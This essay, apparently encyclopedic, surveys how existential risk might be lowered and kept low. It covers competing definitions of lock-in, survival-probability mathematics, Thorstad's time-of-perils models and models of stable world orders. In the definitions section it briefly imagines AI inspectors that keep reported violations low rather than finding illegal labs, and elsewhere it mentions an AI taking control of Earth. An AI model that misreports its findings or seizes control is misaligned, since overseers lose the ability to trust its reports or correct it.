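# Locking in low existential risk: lasting political arrangements, automated enforcement and the dangers of lock-in

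## What does it mean to lock in low existential risk?

Locking in low existential risk means reducing the chance that humanity destroys itself or permanently ruins its prospects, and then keeping that chance low for centuries or much longer. The idea comes from philosophers and others who write about the very long-run future. A common example is a ban on weapons that could end civilisation, such as an engineered pathogen that a small group could make and release. Most laws can survive a lapse, as when a state fails to collect a tax one year and collects it the next, but a lapse in this ban might leave nobody to restore it. The ban therefore has to hold every year, under every government, which requires an arrangement that outlasts the people who set it up.

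An arrangement that lasts is also hard to correct. The founders may draw the ban so widely that it stops useful medical research, or they may give its enforcers powers that later officials abuse. If the arrangement can withstand coups, elections and changes of opinion, people who discover such a mistake two hundred years later will struggle to fix it. Much of the disagreement over the project is about how far an arrangement can be made to last while still allowing such mistakes to be corrected.

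### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. If the same regime never ended, it would count as existential, even with billions of people alive under it. Bostrom's 2013 definition keeps both halves and specifies potential "for desirable future development". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses the 2013 version. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that has produced much of the recent work on lock-in. An existential catastrophe is the event, and existential risk is its probability,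 which writers usually state per century.

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ. Greaves (2023) surveys them in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and discusses, among other choices, whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. Potential is roughly the best that humanity could still achieve, while expected value depends on how well things will probably go. If a good future remains possible but becomes very unlikely, expected value falls even though potential stays the same. Such cases also cause most of the difficulty in defining lock-in.

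Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form it cannot escape. Ord calls the opposite condition existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, though not necessarily zero. A ten-year moratorium on dangerous pathogen research would not amount to existential security, however strictly governments observed it, because the danger would return when the moratorium ended. A world would come much closer if it had the pathogens under control and its institutions reliably caught each new danger of that size as it appeared.

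Many proposals for reaching such a condition involve a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It need not be a government, since Bostrom allows that a moral code could form a singleton with no central office if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not qualify while independent space colonies remained within reach.

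Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. AGI inspectors could, for instance, watch every biology laboratory in the world for less than human inspectors would cost. Alignment means making an AI system competently pursue the goals its designers intend. If the designers want the inspectors to find illegal laboratories, but training produces inspectors that keep the number of reported violations low, the system is misaligned. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment is an unsolved problem, but that people could probably solve it given enough time and effort.

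Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. After that point, no new invention could unsettle an established order as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. The list of weapons that a ban had to cover would also stop growing.

The idea of lock-in developed over about two decades. In a 2005 note, published in a journal the following year, Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. Ord's 2020 book included lock-in in its account of existential catastrophe, and proposed that humanity reach safety first and deliberate about its future afterwards. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) shifted the focus from regimes to goals, reviewing whether an AGI could permanently fix its own goals. In 2022 MacAskill gave value lock-in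 a chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted their longer treatment, which examined whether lock-in would be feasible and only briefly discussed whether it was likely. In the Better Futures essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, MacAskill argued that extinction is not the only event of this century whose effects could last as long as civilisation does.

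### Three accounts of lock-in

Social scientists use the term in a more modest sense. *Path dependence* means that past decisions constrain later ones, and lock-in is a stronger condition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the word to the processes that make a choice difficult to reverse, such as sunk costs, organisational routine and the need to coordinate with everyone else who has made the same choice. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses a stricter definition, under which the past choice must make the alternatives effectively unavailable.

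Both versions depend on what people are still able to do, as does Ord's, on a far larger scale. In his book, as quoted by Finnveden and colleagues, lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". The *Value lock-in* entry on the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, similarly requires that the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

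Suppose one woman gains control of the whole world and imposes an official creed. Medicine keeps her alive indefinitely, and no one can overthrow her. She could abolish the creed with a single order, but she never will, because she believes in it and makes sure she never hears an argument against it. Is the creed locked in?

On Ord's definition, whether the creed is locked in depends on whose abilities count. It is locked in for the ruler's subjects, who cannot change it, but not for the ruler, who can. Counting only the subjects would not remove the difficulty if she handed the government to AI systems designed to be averse to any change of creed. These systems would have the physical means to change it but would not use them. Whether they have the *option* depends on what an ability is, which seems a poor basis for a forecast. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's definition because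 it requires anyone who applies it to specify which entities have which options.

Their own definition uses probability instead of ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards, with far fewer outcomes left that have more than a trivial chance. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than anyone alive, but who still has to treat things like the weather as random. When the ruler was one of several contenders for power, the observer would have given many creeds a chance. Once she is secure and her character is plain, the observer expects this creed to last, so it is locked in even though she could order it changed.

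The same test also covers events that do not hold the world in a fixed state. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in event. They would also count many independent groups leaving to colonise space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently infeasible. Existential security would pass the test too, because nobody knows before humanity reaches it whether civilisation will suffer a catastrophe, and afterwards survival is far more likely.

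In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows but argues for a different central concept. He objects that the word "lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, when he thinks one of the central cases it should cover is rulers who could change course but won't. Defining lock-in as mere persistence does not work well either, because a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust never settles into one condition, yet its range of futures has narrowed. Similarly, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of advanced AI, the winner's form of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how well everything afterwards goes. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson, reviewing *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*,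 took value lock-in to mean a point at which the values that control actions stop changing, which is close to the persistence reading.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that meets three conditions. It could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future. The ruler's creed meets all three if a rival with other beliefs might have beaten her and the creed makes the world noticeably better or worse.

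This account has an advantage in less clear-cut cases. If the ruler is open-minded and has a fair chance of stepping down in some later century, the fate of the creed is uncertain again, and there is no good yes-or-no answer about whether it is locked in. MacAskill grants that a dictator might cede power or reflect on her values at length, so that many futures stay open. Her rise still matters for the long run, because it makes permanent entrenchment more likely and wide moral debate less likely. He sees lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins.

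The accounts disagree because Ord's concerns what someone is able to do, while the other two concern what will probably happen. Probability is more useful for judging whether a weapons ban will hold, because a ban that any government could repeal but none ever does protects people as well as one that nobody can repeal.

But the probability account loses something valuable by ignoring whether people are able to change an arrangement. Suppose that, instead of the ruler, there is a parliament that keeps full power to lift a ban on engineered pathogens and reviews the ban every decade, but will almost certainly never lift it. The observer can predict that the ban will last as confidently as that the creed will, so the probability account counts both as locked in. Most people would feel differently about the two cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede more generally that their definition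 does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and remains willing to change its mind. Anyone who hopes to make low risk permanent without also locking in mistakes has to add that distinction to the definition.

### A prohibition, a ruling group, a set of values

What is locked in also matters. Finnveden and colleagues think future AI systems could, over very long periods, preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, obedience to whatever a particular group of humans would have wanted, or reverence for a particular religion. The ban prohibits one kind of action and leaves other political choices open, at least in principle. Permanent obedience to a group settles who decides, while permanent reverence for a religion settles what people care about, whoever is deciding.

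Each of these can occur without the others. MacAskill describes two countries that sign a treaty and verify that all the military and police AI on both sides is aligned with it. The treaty could then last through changes of government in both countries. An immortal dictator can stay in power while changing her opinions many times. Values can also become fixed without a dictator. If parents and companies could choose the preferences of the children and AI systems they create, they might pass on the moral outlook of their day, and new generations would no longer bring new outlooks. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular ruler or regime.

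The far-reaching version of this last possibility is global value lock-in. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, this happens when every powerful actor comes to hold values from a much smaller part of the original range and is very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and substantially affect the value of the long-run future.

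People who want a permanent ban often fear a permanent ruler or creed, and these positions are consistent. Some bad outcomes need only happen once, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to prevent them, whether the outcome is the lock-in of bad values or the use of a civilisation-ending weapon. They suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill and Assadi similarly propose that major international treaties include clauses under which they continue only if their parties reauthorise them.

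The three are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Somebody has to enforce the ban, and an agency strong enough to stop every group on Earth from building a forbidden weapon may also be strong enough to prevent its own replacement. Somebody also has to interpret the ban, because the people who write it can't foresee every technology it will have to cover. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if AI upheld it and the government had no rival states to compete with. Whoever drafted such a constitution would be deciding much more than which weapons to prohibit.

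MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the worry with a numerical example in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with bioweapons, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. On these figures, MacAskill and Assadi judge the world government to be the worse choice, even though it minimises existential risk. The 5% loss rests on an assumption about the side effects of enforcing a bioweapons ban this way, and a way of enforcing the same ban that preserved diversity and political freedom would avoid it.

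## How low must the risk fall, and for how long?

The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example removed a 1% risk of extinction from a single century. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000 years. Anyone who wants to keep humanity safe permanently therefore needs to know how far the risk must fall and whether it must keep falling.

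### Constant risk and falling risk

Let r be the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century, assuming none has happened before. If r never changes, the chance of getting through n centuries is (1 − r)^n. For small r, this falls to one half when n is about 0.69/r. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so an even chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about 7 in 100,000 per century. For a billion years, the risk must be about 7 in 100 million per century. A 99% chance of lasting either length of time requires a risk about seventy times lower.

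Current estimates are far above these levels. Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and if that risk persisted every century, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving four centuries. He puts natural risk, from sources such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 per century, which is still too high for the longer targets. Even if a perfect weapons ban and perfectly safe AI removed every danger that people create, that natural risk, if constant, would leave a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically none of lasting a billion.

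Risk may also change over time. If it is r₁ in the first century, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ). Provided no single century brings certain catastrophe, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. Taking logarithms shows why. Since ln(1 − x) is never greater than −x, if the sum grows without limit, the logarithm of the product goes to minus infinity and the product goes to zero. Conversely, ln(1 − x) is at least −2x whenever x is at most one half, so a finite sum keeps the logarithm finite and the product above zero.

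Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that. The risks for all the centuries add up to 20%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%.

Even if the risk of catastrophe falls towards zero, it may not fall fast enough to give humanity any chance of surviving forever. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1. But the sum grows so slowly that humanity still has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and a 19% chance of lasting a billion. Most people would happily accept those odds, which suggests that requiring humanity to survive forever is stricter than anyone needs.

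Lapses do more damage. Suppose an arrangement removed all risk except in one century out of every thousand, when it failed and the risk returned to 20%. The average risk would be only 2 in 10,000 per century, but humanity would have an 11% chance of lasting a million years.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because so many future lives depend on it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that the first belief tends to undermine the second, and developed the case further in *High risk, low reward*.

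He starts with what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the risk r is the same in every century, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Adding up v(1 − r)^i over all future centuries i gives the expected value of the future:

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of value. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

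Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. It adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Survival is worth v/r, which is this century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. The gain doesn't depend on r because, when risk is higher, the policy prevents more of it but the future it saves is shorter in expectation. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century of value.

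If later centuries are better than this one, reducing risk now is worth more, but the increase is smaller than one might expect when risk is high. Suppose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century, counting this one as the first, is worth a hundred times as much as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 centuries of present value if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 if it is 0.2%. Under this assumption, people who think the risk is low have far more reason to reduce it than people who think it is high.

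Thorstad also considers policies whose effects last. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries of value, so an international body that kept humanity perfectly safe for 300 years and then dissolved would add three. If a policy cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, the gain is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

With r at 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. But the value grows without limit as f approaches 1. A permanent 99.9% cut, from 20% to 0.02%, would be worth about 5,000 centuries. Proposals to lock in low risk aim for cuts this large, and most of the value comes from reducing the risk further once it is already below 1%.

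The remaining model allows risk to be high at first and low later. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Let the perilous period last N centuries with risk r in each, and let s be the risk per century afterwards. The value of the future is then

V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − s)/s

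and a policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term can never exceed one century's value. The second can be enormous. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, by the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period and by the value of the safe future beyond it. With a risk of 20% during the perilous period, *High risk, low reward* gives these values, in centuries, for a 10% cut in this century's risk:

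| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries, so the safe future that would follow adds little expected value, however good it would be. Even if the risk then fell to 7 in 100 million per century, low enough to give an even chance of lasting a billion years, the 10% cut would be worth only about five centuries. If the perilous period lasted two centuries instead of fifty, the cut would be worth about 230,000 centuries. Thorstad therefore concludes that someone who thinks risk is high can defend the astronomical value of reducing it only by believing in a short perilous period followed by very low risk.

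Under that belief, a higher risk can make reducing it more valuable, because the second term contains r(1 − r)^(N−1), which grows with r as long as r is below 1/N. A 10% cut is worth more at a risk of 20% than at 10% if the danger lasts two centuries, but less if it lasts ten.

### Why Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so Thorstad thinks the same reasoning points to rising risk unless humanity learns to manage it. He accepts that institutions founded today might reduce risk for several centuries, but finds it much less plausible that they or their successors will still be doing so in millions of years.

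Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or how it would reduce risk so far, and he tests the idea on some of the virtues Ord lists. A more united humanity would stop treating global safety as somebody else's problem. But two countries each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so Thorstad reckons that unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to countries of that size, which is orders of magnitude less than needed. A more patient humanity would give future generations a voice through citizens' assemblies or special commissioners, but voters might reject any government much more patient than they are.

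A more exact argument, which Thorstad considers among the best, is based on economic growth. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which society divides its workers and research between consumption and safety. Risk rises with the output of consumption goods and falls with the output of safety goods. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they shift resources towards safety. If they shift fast enough, risk eventually falls exponentially. The sum of the risks over time is then finite, which is the condition for a chance of surviving indefinitely.

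Thorstad replies that engineered pathogens and rogue AI come from advances in technology, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be unwise. The model's reassuring results also assume that society allocates its resources optimally, but each country has an incentive to leave global safety to the others.

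Space settlement would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could survive an AI that had taken control of Earth, and he suspects that terrorists able to infect everyone on Earth could also get a pathogen to Mars. Distances between stars might give better protection, but settling other star systems would take many millennia, which is too long because the perilous period has to be short.

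These objections do not rule out AI as a way to end the perilous period, because Thorstad deliberately sets it aside. He mentions that AI might do this by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but says the question is too large for the paper. Many people who expect risk to fall expect AI to be the reason, so his case is against the other arguments for a time of perils and does not refute the hypothesis itself.

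### How surprising would a fall in risk be?

Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's work on AGI and lock-in, thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. In a September 2022 comment on the EA Forum post *the discount rate is not zero*, he argued that wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pathogens, and local production would let industry regrow after a disruption. He also argued that aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce weapons treaties for billions of years. Pablo's *Duration of the time of perils* cites these reasons as the case for a perilous period of only a few centuries.

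Each of these would need its own argument, but the mathematical part of Shulman's reply does not depend on his being right about any particular technology. He thinks civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching such a safe state, and points out that much smaller chances would still leave a very long expected future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that risk stays at 20% per century and a 50% chance that it is one in a million. The future would last four centuries on average in the first case and about a million in the second, so the expected future is about half a million centuries. Averaging the two risks first would wrongly give a risk of about 10% per century and a future of nine centuries. Even if the safe case had only a 1% chance, the expected future would be about 10,000 centuries.

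Shulman credits the principle to the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. Economists have argued about how far his result holds for money, but it holds for survival because the chance of lasting n centuries is the average of the chances under each possible level of risk.

The same reasoning makes constant risk a stronger assumption than it looks. With even odds that the risk per century is 20% or one in a million, an observer should put the risk in the first century at 10%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the observer has good evidence of living in the safe world, because the chance of surviving that long in the dangerous one is only 11%. The estimate for the eleventh century drops to about 2%, even though the true risk in each world has never changed. A model with a single fixed r leaves out this effect, in which the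 worlds that last a long time are mostly those where the risk was low.

Thorstad granted in discussion on the EA Forum that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. But he argued that even a probability that small needs support, because existential risk would have to rise, then drop by several orders of magnitude and stay low for ever, and few quantities in nature behave like that. Without a positive argument, he suggested, one might reasonably give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, perhaps less than one in a billion.

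One critic answered that the alternatives are strange too. Risk can't always have been as high as 20% per century, because our species would then have had less than one chance in 10^290 of surviving its 300,000 years. So anyone who thinks risk is high now already believes that it has jumped, and the critic saw no reason to find a later fall much more surprising than risk staying high. Another participant pointed out that risk could also oscillate or wander, and that Thorstad was disputing only the version in which a short period of peril is followed by very low risk. The critic conceded that this weakened the argument, but still thought that general considerations could not justify a probability as low as Thorstad's.

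The critic seems right about the extreme odds, but a comparison from the same discussion gives Thorstad some support. When an infection or a gunshot puts someone's life in danger, the risk of death commonly returns to about its old level afterwards and rarely falls far below it. If existential risk likewise returned to Ord's natural level of one in 10,000, humanity would still have less than an even chance of lasting a million years. Existential security that lasting would require making humanity safer than it was before it invented any dangerous technologies.

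### Recurring dangers and one-off dangers

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring risk by the century. Nuclear-armed states could go to war in any century in which they exist, so that danger recurs. Other dangers may come from a step that humanity takes only once, such as building the first AI systems more capable than people. If nobody knows when that step will come, forecasters spread its one-time risk across many centuries.

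Suppose the step carries a 50% chance of catastrophe and there is no other danger. A forecaster who knows only that the step did not happen in the last century might use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not yet occurred. This gives a one-in-three chance that the step comes in the next century, one in four for the century after if it has still not come, and so on. The probability of catastrophe is then 1/6 in the next century, 1/12 in the one after and 1/20 in the third. By the hundredth century it is about one in 10,000. Over all future centuries, these probabilities add up to one half.

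The risk over the next century is one in six, the same as Ord's estimate. In the Simple Model, that risk implies an expected future of five centuries, but here humanity has an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Nuclear weapons suggest that real dangers may not behave this way. They were invented once, but the danger they created has never gone away, and it rises and falls with relations between states. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that AI could also pose a lasting danger, because a system that starts out aligned may become misaligned later, or someone may misuse it, so people have to guard against it continually. After adding the risks from new inventions and easier access to dangerous tools, the post estimates that humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years. Readers who replied to Shulman's comment disagreed just as widely. One thought misaligned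 AI alone might keep the risk at 1% to 5% per century, while another put the total risk at about one in a million once a safe state had arrived.

Risk also rises with the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. If each of ten laboratories has a 0.1% chance per century of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone, the total risk is about 1%. With a hundred such laboratories it is nearly 10%. Living in more separate places can reduce the risk. If ten settlements each have a 10% chance of destruction in a century, and these chances are independent, the probability of losing all ten is one in ten billion. A weapon able to reach every settlement would end that independence and could make the risk much higher. A growing civilisation could therefore become much safer or much more dangerous, and a constant r cannot represent either change.

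### When protection wears off

Thorstad's formula for a permanent cut assumes that a policy's effect never weakens. Even slow decay greatly reduces the policy's value. In the Simple Model, permanently halving a risk of 0.1% per century is worth 1,000 centuries of value. If the policy loses 1% of its remaining effect every century, it is worth about 47 centuries. In calculations posted on the EA Forum for a range of starting risks, the same rate of decay reduces the policy's value by between 80% and 97%.

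At a decay of 1% per century, a policy would still have half its original effect after 6,900 years, which is longer than recorded history. Real policies would probably wear off faster, because later generations have to maintain them and because a growing share of the risk would come from new dangers that the policies were not designed to address.

The time of perils model may avoid this problem, depending on what keeps the risk low after the dangerous period. In this model, a policy that gets humanity through a dangerous century has achieved its purpose even if it lapses afterwards, because the later risk is low anyway. If the world becomes safe because dangerous technology runs out, or because defences become cheap and universal, decay may do little harm. If it is safe only because of an enforced ban, the ban can itself decay. Suppose a ban cuts the risk from 20% to 0.01% per century and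 then loses 1% of its remaining effect each century. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 2,800 years, against nearly 700,000 if the ban never weakened.

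## Does the world tend to settle into a stable state?

People can repair or replace a ban that weakens, and over thousands of years they would get many chances to find an arrangement that lasts or to stumble into a terrible one that does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, given enough time, the world is likely to settle into some lasting arrangement. If it has some fixed chance every year of entering a stable state, meaning a condition very likely to persist for a very long time, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

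### A model with three endings

Suppose a world is still open, meaning its politics and values could go many different ways. Each year it has a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 0.2% chance of entering a safe stable order, such as a lasting, well-run weapons ban, and a 0.1% chance of entering a bad one, such as a permanent tyranny. Suppose also, for now, that all three are absorbing states, so the world never leaves one after entering it.

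The world then has a 0.4% chance per year of ceasing to be open. It has a 67% chance of still being open after a century and a 2% chance after a thousand years. The average wait is 1/0.004, or 250 years. To find the chance that the world ends in the safe order, add up its chances of entering that order in the first year, the second year and so on:

0.002 × (1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + …) = 0.002/0.004 = 50%

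The same sum gives 25% for extinction and 25% for the bad order.

Only the ratios between the three yearly chances affect where the world ends up. If people halved all three, the average wait would double to 500 years, but the odds would still be 25%, 50% and 25%. Delay would improve the odds only if people used the extra time to make the safe order easier to reach or the other endings harder.

These rates are only illustrative, and they can't have held in the past. States have existed for about 5,000 years. If a lasting world order of either kind had had a 0.3% chance of appearing in each of those years, the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 10 million. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so we can infer little about the future from its absence so far. That is a fair reply, but the argument then depends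 on the annual chance having arisen only recently.

The chance must also not shrink too fast. If the combined 0.4% halved every century, the world would have about a 45% chance of staying open for ever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if various stable states seem fairly likely now and later become permanently very unlikely, something must have made them so, and that would itself be a minimal kind of stabilisation. This answer works, but it weakens the conclusion. A world in which rival powers permanently stopped one another from founding a global order would count as partly stabilised, even if its borders, laws and religions kept changing. That kind of stability gives no reason to expect a lasting weapons ban.

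### When stable orders can break down

Now suppose that each of the two orders has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of collapsing and returning the world to its open condition. An order would still last 100,000 years on average, about twenty times as long as political states have existed. But extinction would be the only absorbing state, and the world would eventually reach it with probability 1.

Each time the world leaves its open condition, it has a 25% chance of going extinct. On average it therefore passes through three orders first, two safe and one bad. The expected time to extinction is about 301,000 years, of which the world spends 1,000 in the open condition and the rest in the orders. The odds of finding it in each condition change as follows:

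| Years from now | Extinct | Safe order | Bad order | Still or again open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 49% | 24% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 49% | 24% | under 1% |
| 100,000 | 41% | 39% | 19% | under 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 94% | 4% | 2% | under 1% |

Over the next 10,000 years, the odds hardly differ from those in the simpler model, so a planner could ignore the collapses, but over a million years the same orders give almost no protection. Whether an order is stable therefore depends on the timescale. Finnveden and colleagues think the right sort of institution could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions, but they accept that an alien civilisation might overpower it and that usable resources will eventually run out. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

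How long each order lasts can matter more than how likely people are to found it. Suppose the safe order lasts 10,000 years on average, because its founders made it easy to amend, while the bad one lasts a million. The world still enters the safe order twice as often as the bad one, but the expected time before extinction is 20,000 years in the safe order and a million years in the bad one.

An order might also become more durable with age. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant actor could first invest in enough stability to last a few decades, then gradually add more. If the order's chance of collapse halved every century, like the risk of catastrophe in the earlier example, it might never collapse from such causes. The model with a constant leak excludes this possibility because it assumes that the chance of collapse stays the same.

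### Rival pictures of the long run

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman contrast their view with four others. The first is that humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. The second is that Darwinian pressures will spread intelligent life through the stars and make it evolve rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness. The third is that moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to one particular goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. If any of these three is right, the long-run outcome is more or less settled already. The fourth is that nobody will ever be able to foresee what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.

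Their own view, contingent stability, is that it is possible for people to stabilise many features of society for millions of years or longer, but in many different forms, so early events decide which form lasts. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but accept that someone could reasonably argue that extinction, evolution or moral convergence is the probable ending.

The model supports their doubt that the world could stay unpredictable for ever. An unpredictable world with a 0.1% risk of extinction each year would last only about a thousand years on average. To stay unpredictable for millions of years, civilisation would have to keep the risk of extinction very low throughout, and that low risk would be a stable feature of the world even if everything else kept changing.

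In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorts possible futures into four kinds by what civilisation is able to do: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau at roughly the present level or somewhat above it, and a posthuman condition, which would involve changes as large as lifespans of over 500 years. The chance that humanity has gone extinct can only rise over time, as can the chance that it has at some point become posthuman. Bostrom therefore thinks that a plateau or a cycle of collapses becomes less likely the longer the period considered. Unlike extinction, however, a posthuman condition may not be permanent, since civilisation might fall back to a human level.

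Hanson takes recurrent collapse more seriously, and warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive cultural adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. But such a cycle could continue for long only if each collapse carried a very low risk of extinction. If the risk were 1% per collapse, humanity would have about a 50% chance of surviving 69 collapses.

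In international relations, Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that the world will eventually form a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Individuals and groups struggle to be recognised as distinct people or peoples, and as long as no authority stands above states, those who are denied recognition can fight for it. Wendt thinks this struggle pushes the world from a system in which states may conquer one another to a society of states that respect one another's sovereignty, and finally to a world state. He considers any arrangement short of a world state unstable because some people still lack secure recognition. He allows that progress may stall for long periods and that many routes lead to the same end.

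The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that this theory relies on human agency but also neglects it. Shannon also argued that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from the conditions that could make one possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as something of an outlier in debates where almost nobody supports a coercive, centralised world government.

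Even if Wendt is right about the struggle for recognition, extinction could come first. If the yearly chance of a world state is 0.2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, the chance that the world state comes first is only two in three. A world state might not last, either. Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, also thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually, but expects that one using existing forms of government would probably not survive long.

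### Why past upheaval might end

History so far seems to favour unpredictability. Civilisation has been in constant flux, and no political order has lasted even a small fraction of a million years. MacAskill replies that this need not continue, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves around while the wheel spins but always settles into a slot. The ball settles because friction takes away its energy and nobody pushes it again. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end in stability, but it gives no reason to expect societies to settle unless whatever keeps disturbing them will also fade.

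Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore examine four things that have brought down governments or changed what they stood for, and explain why each might stop.

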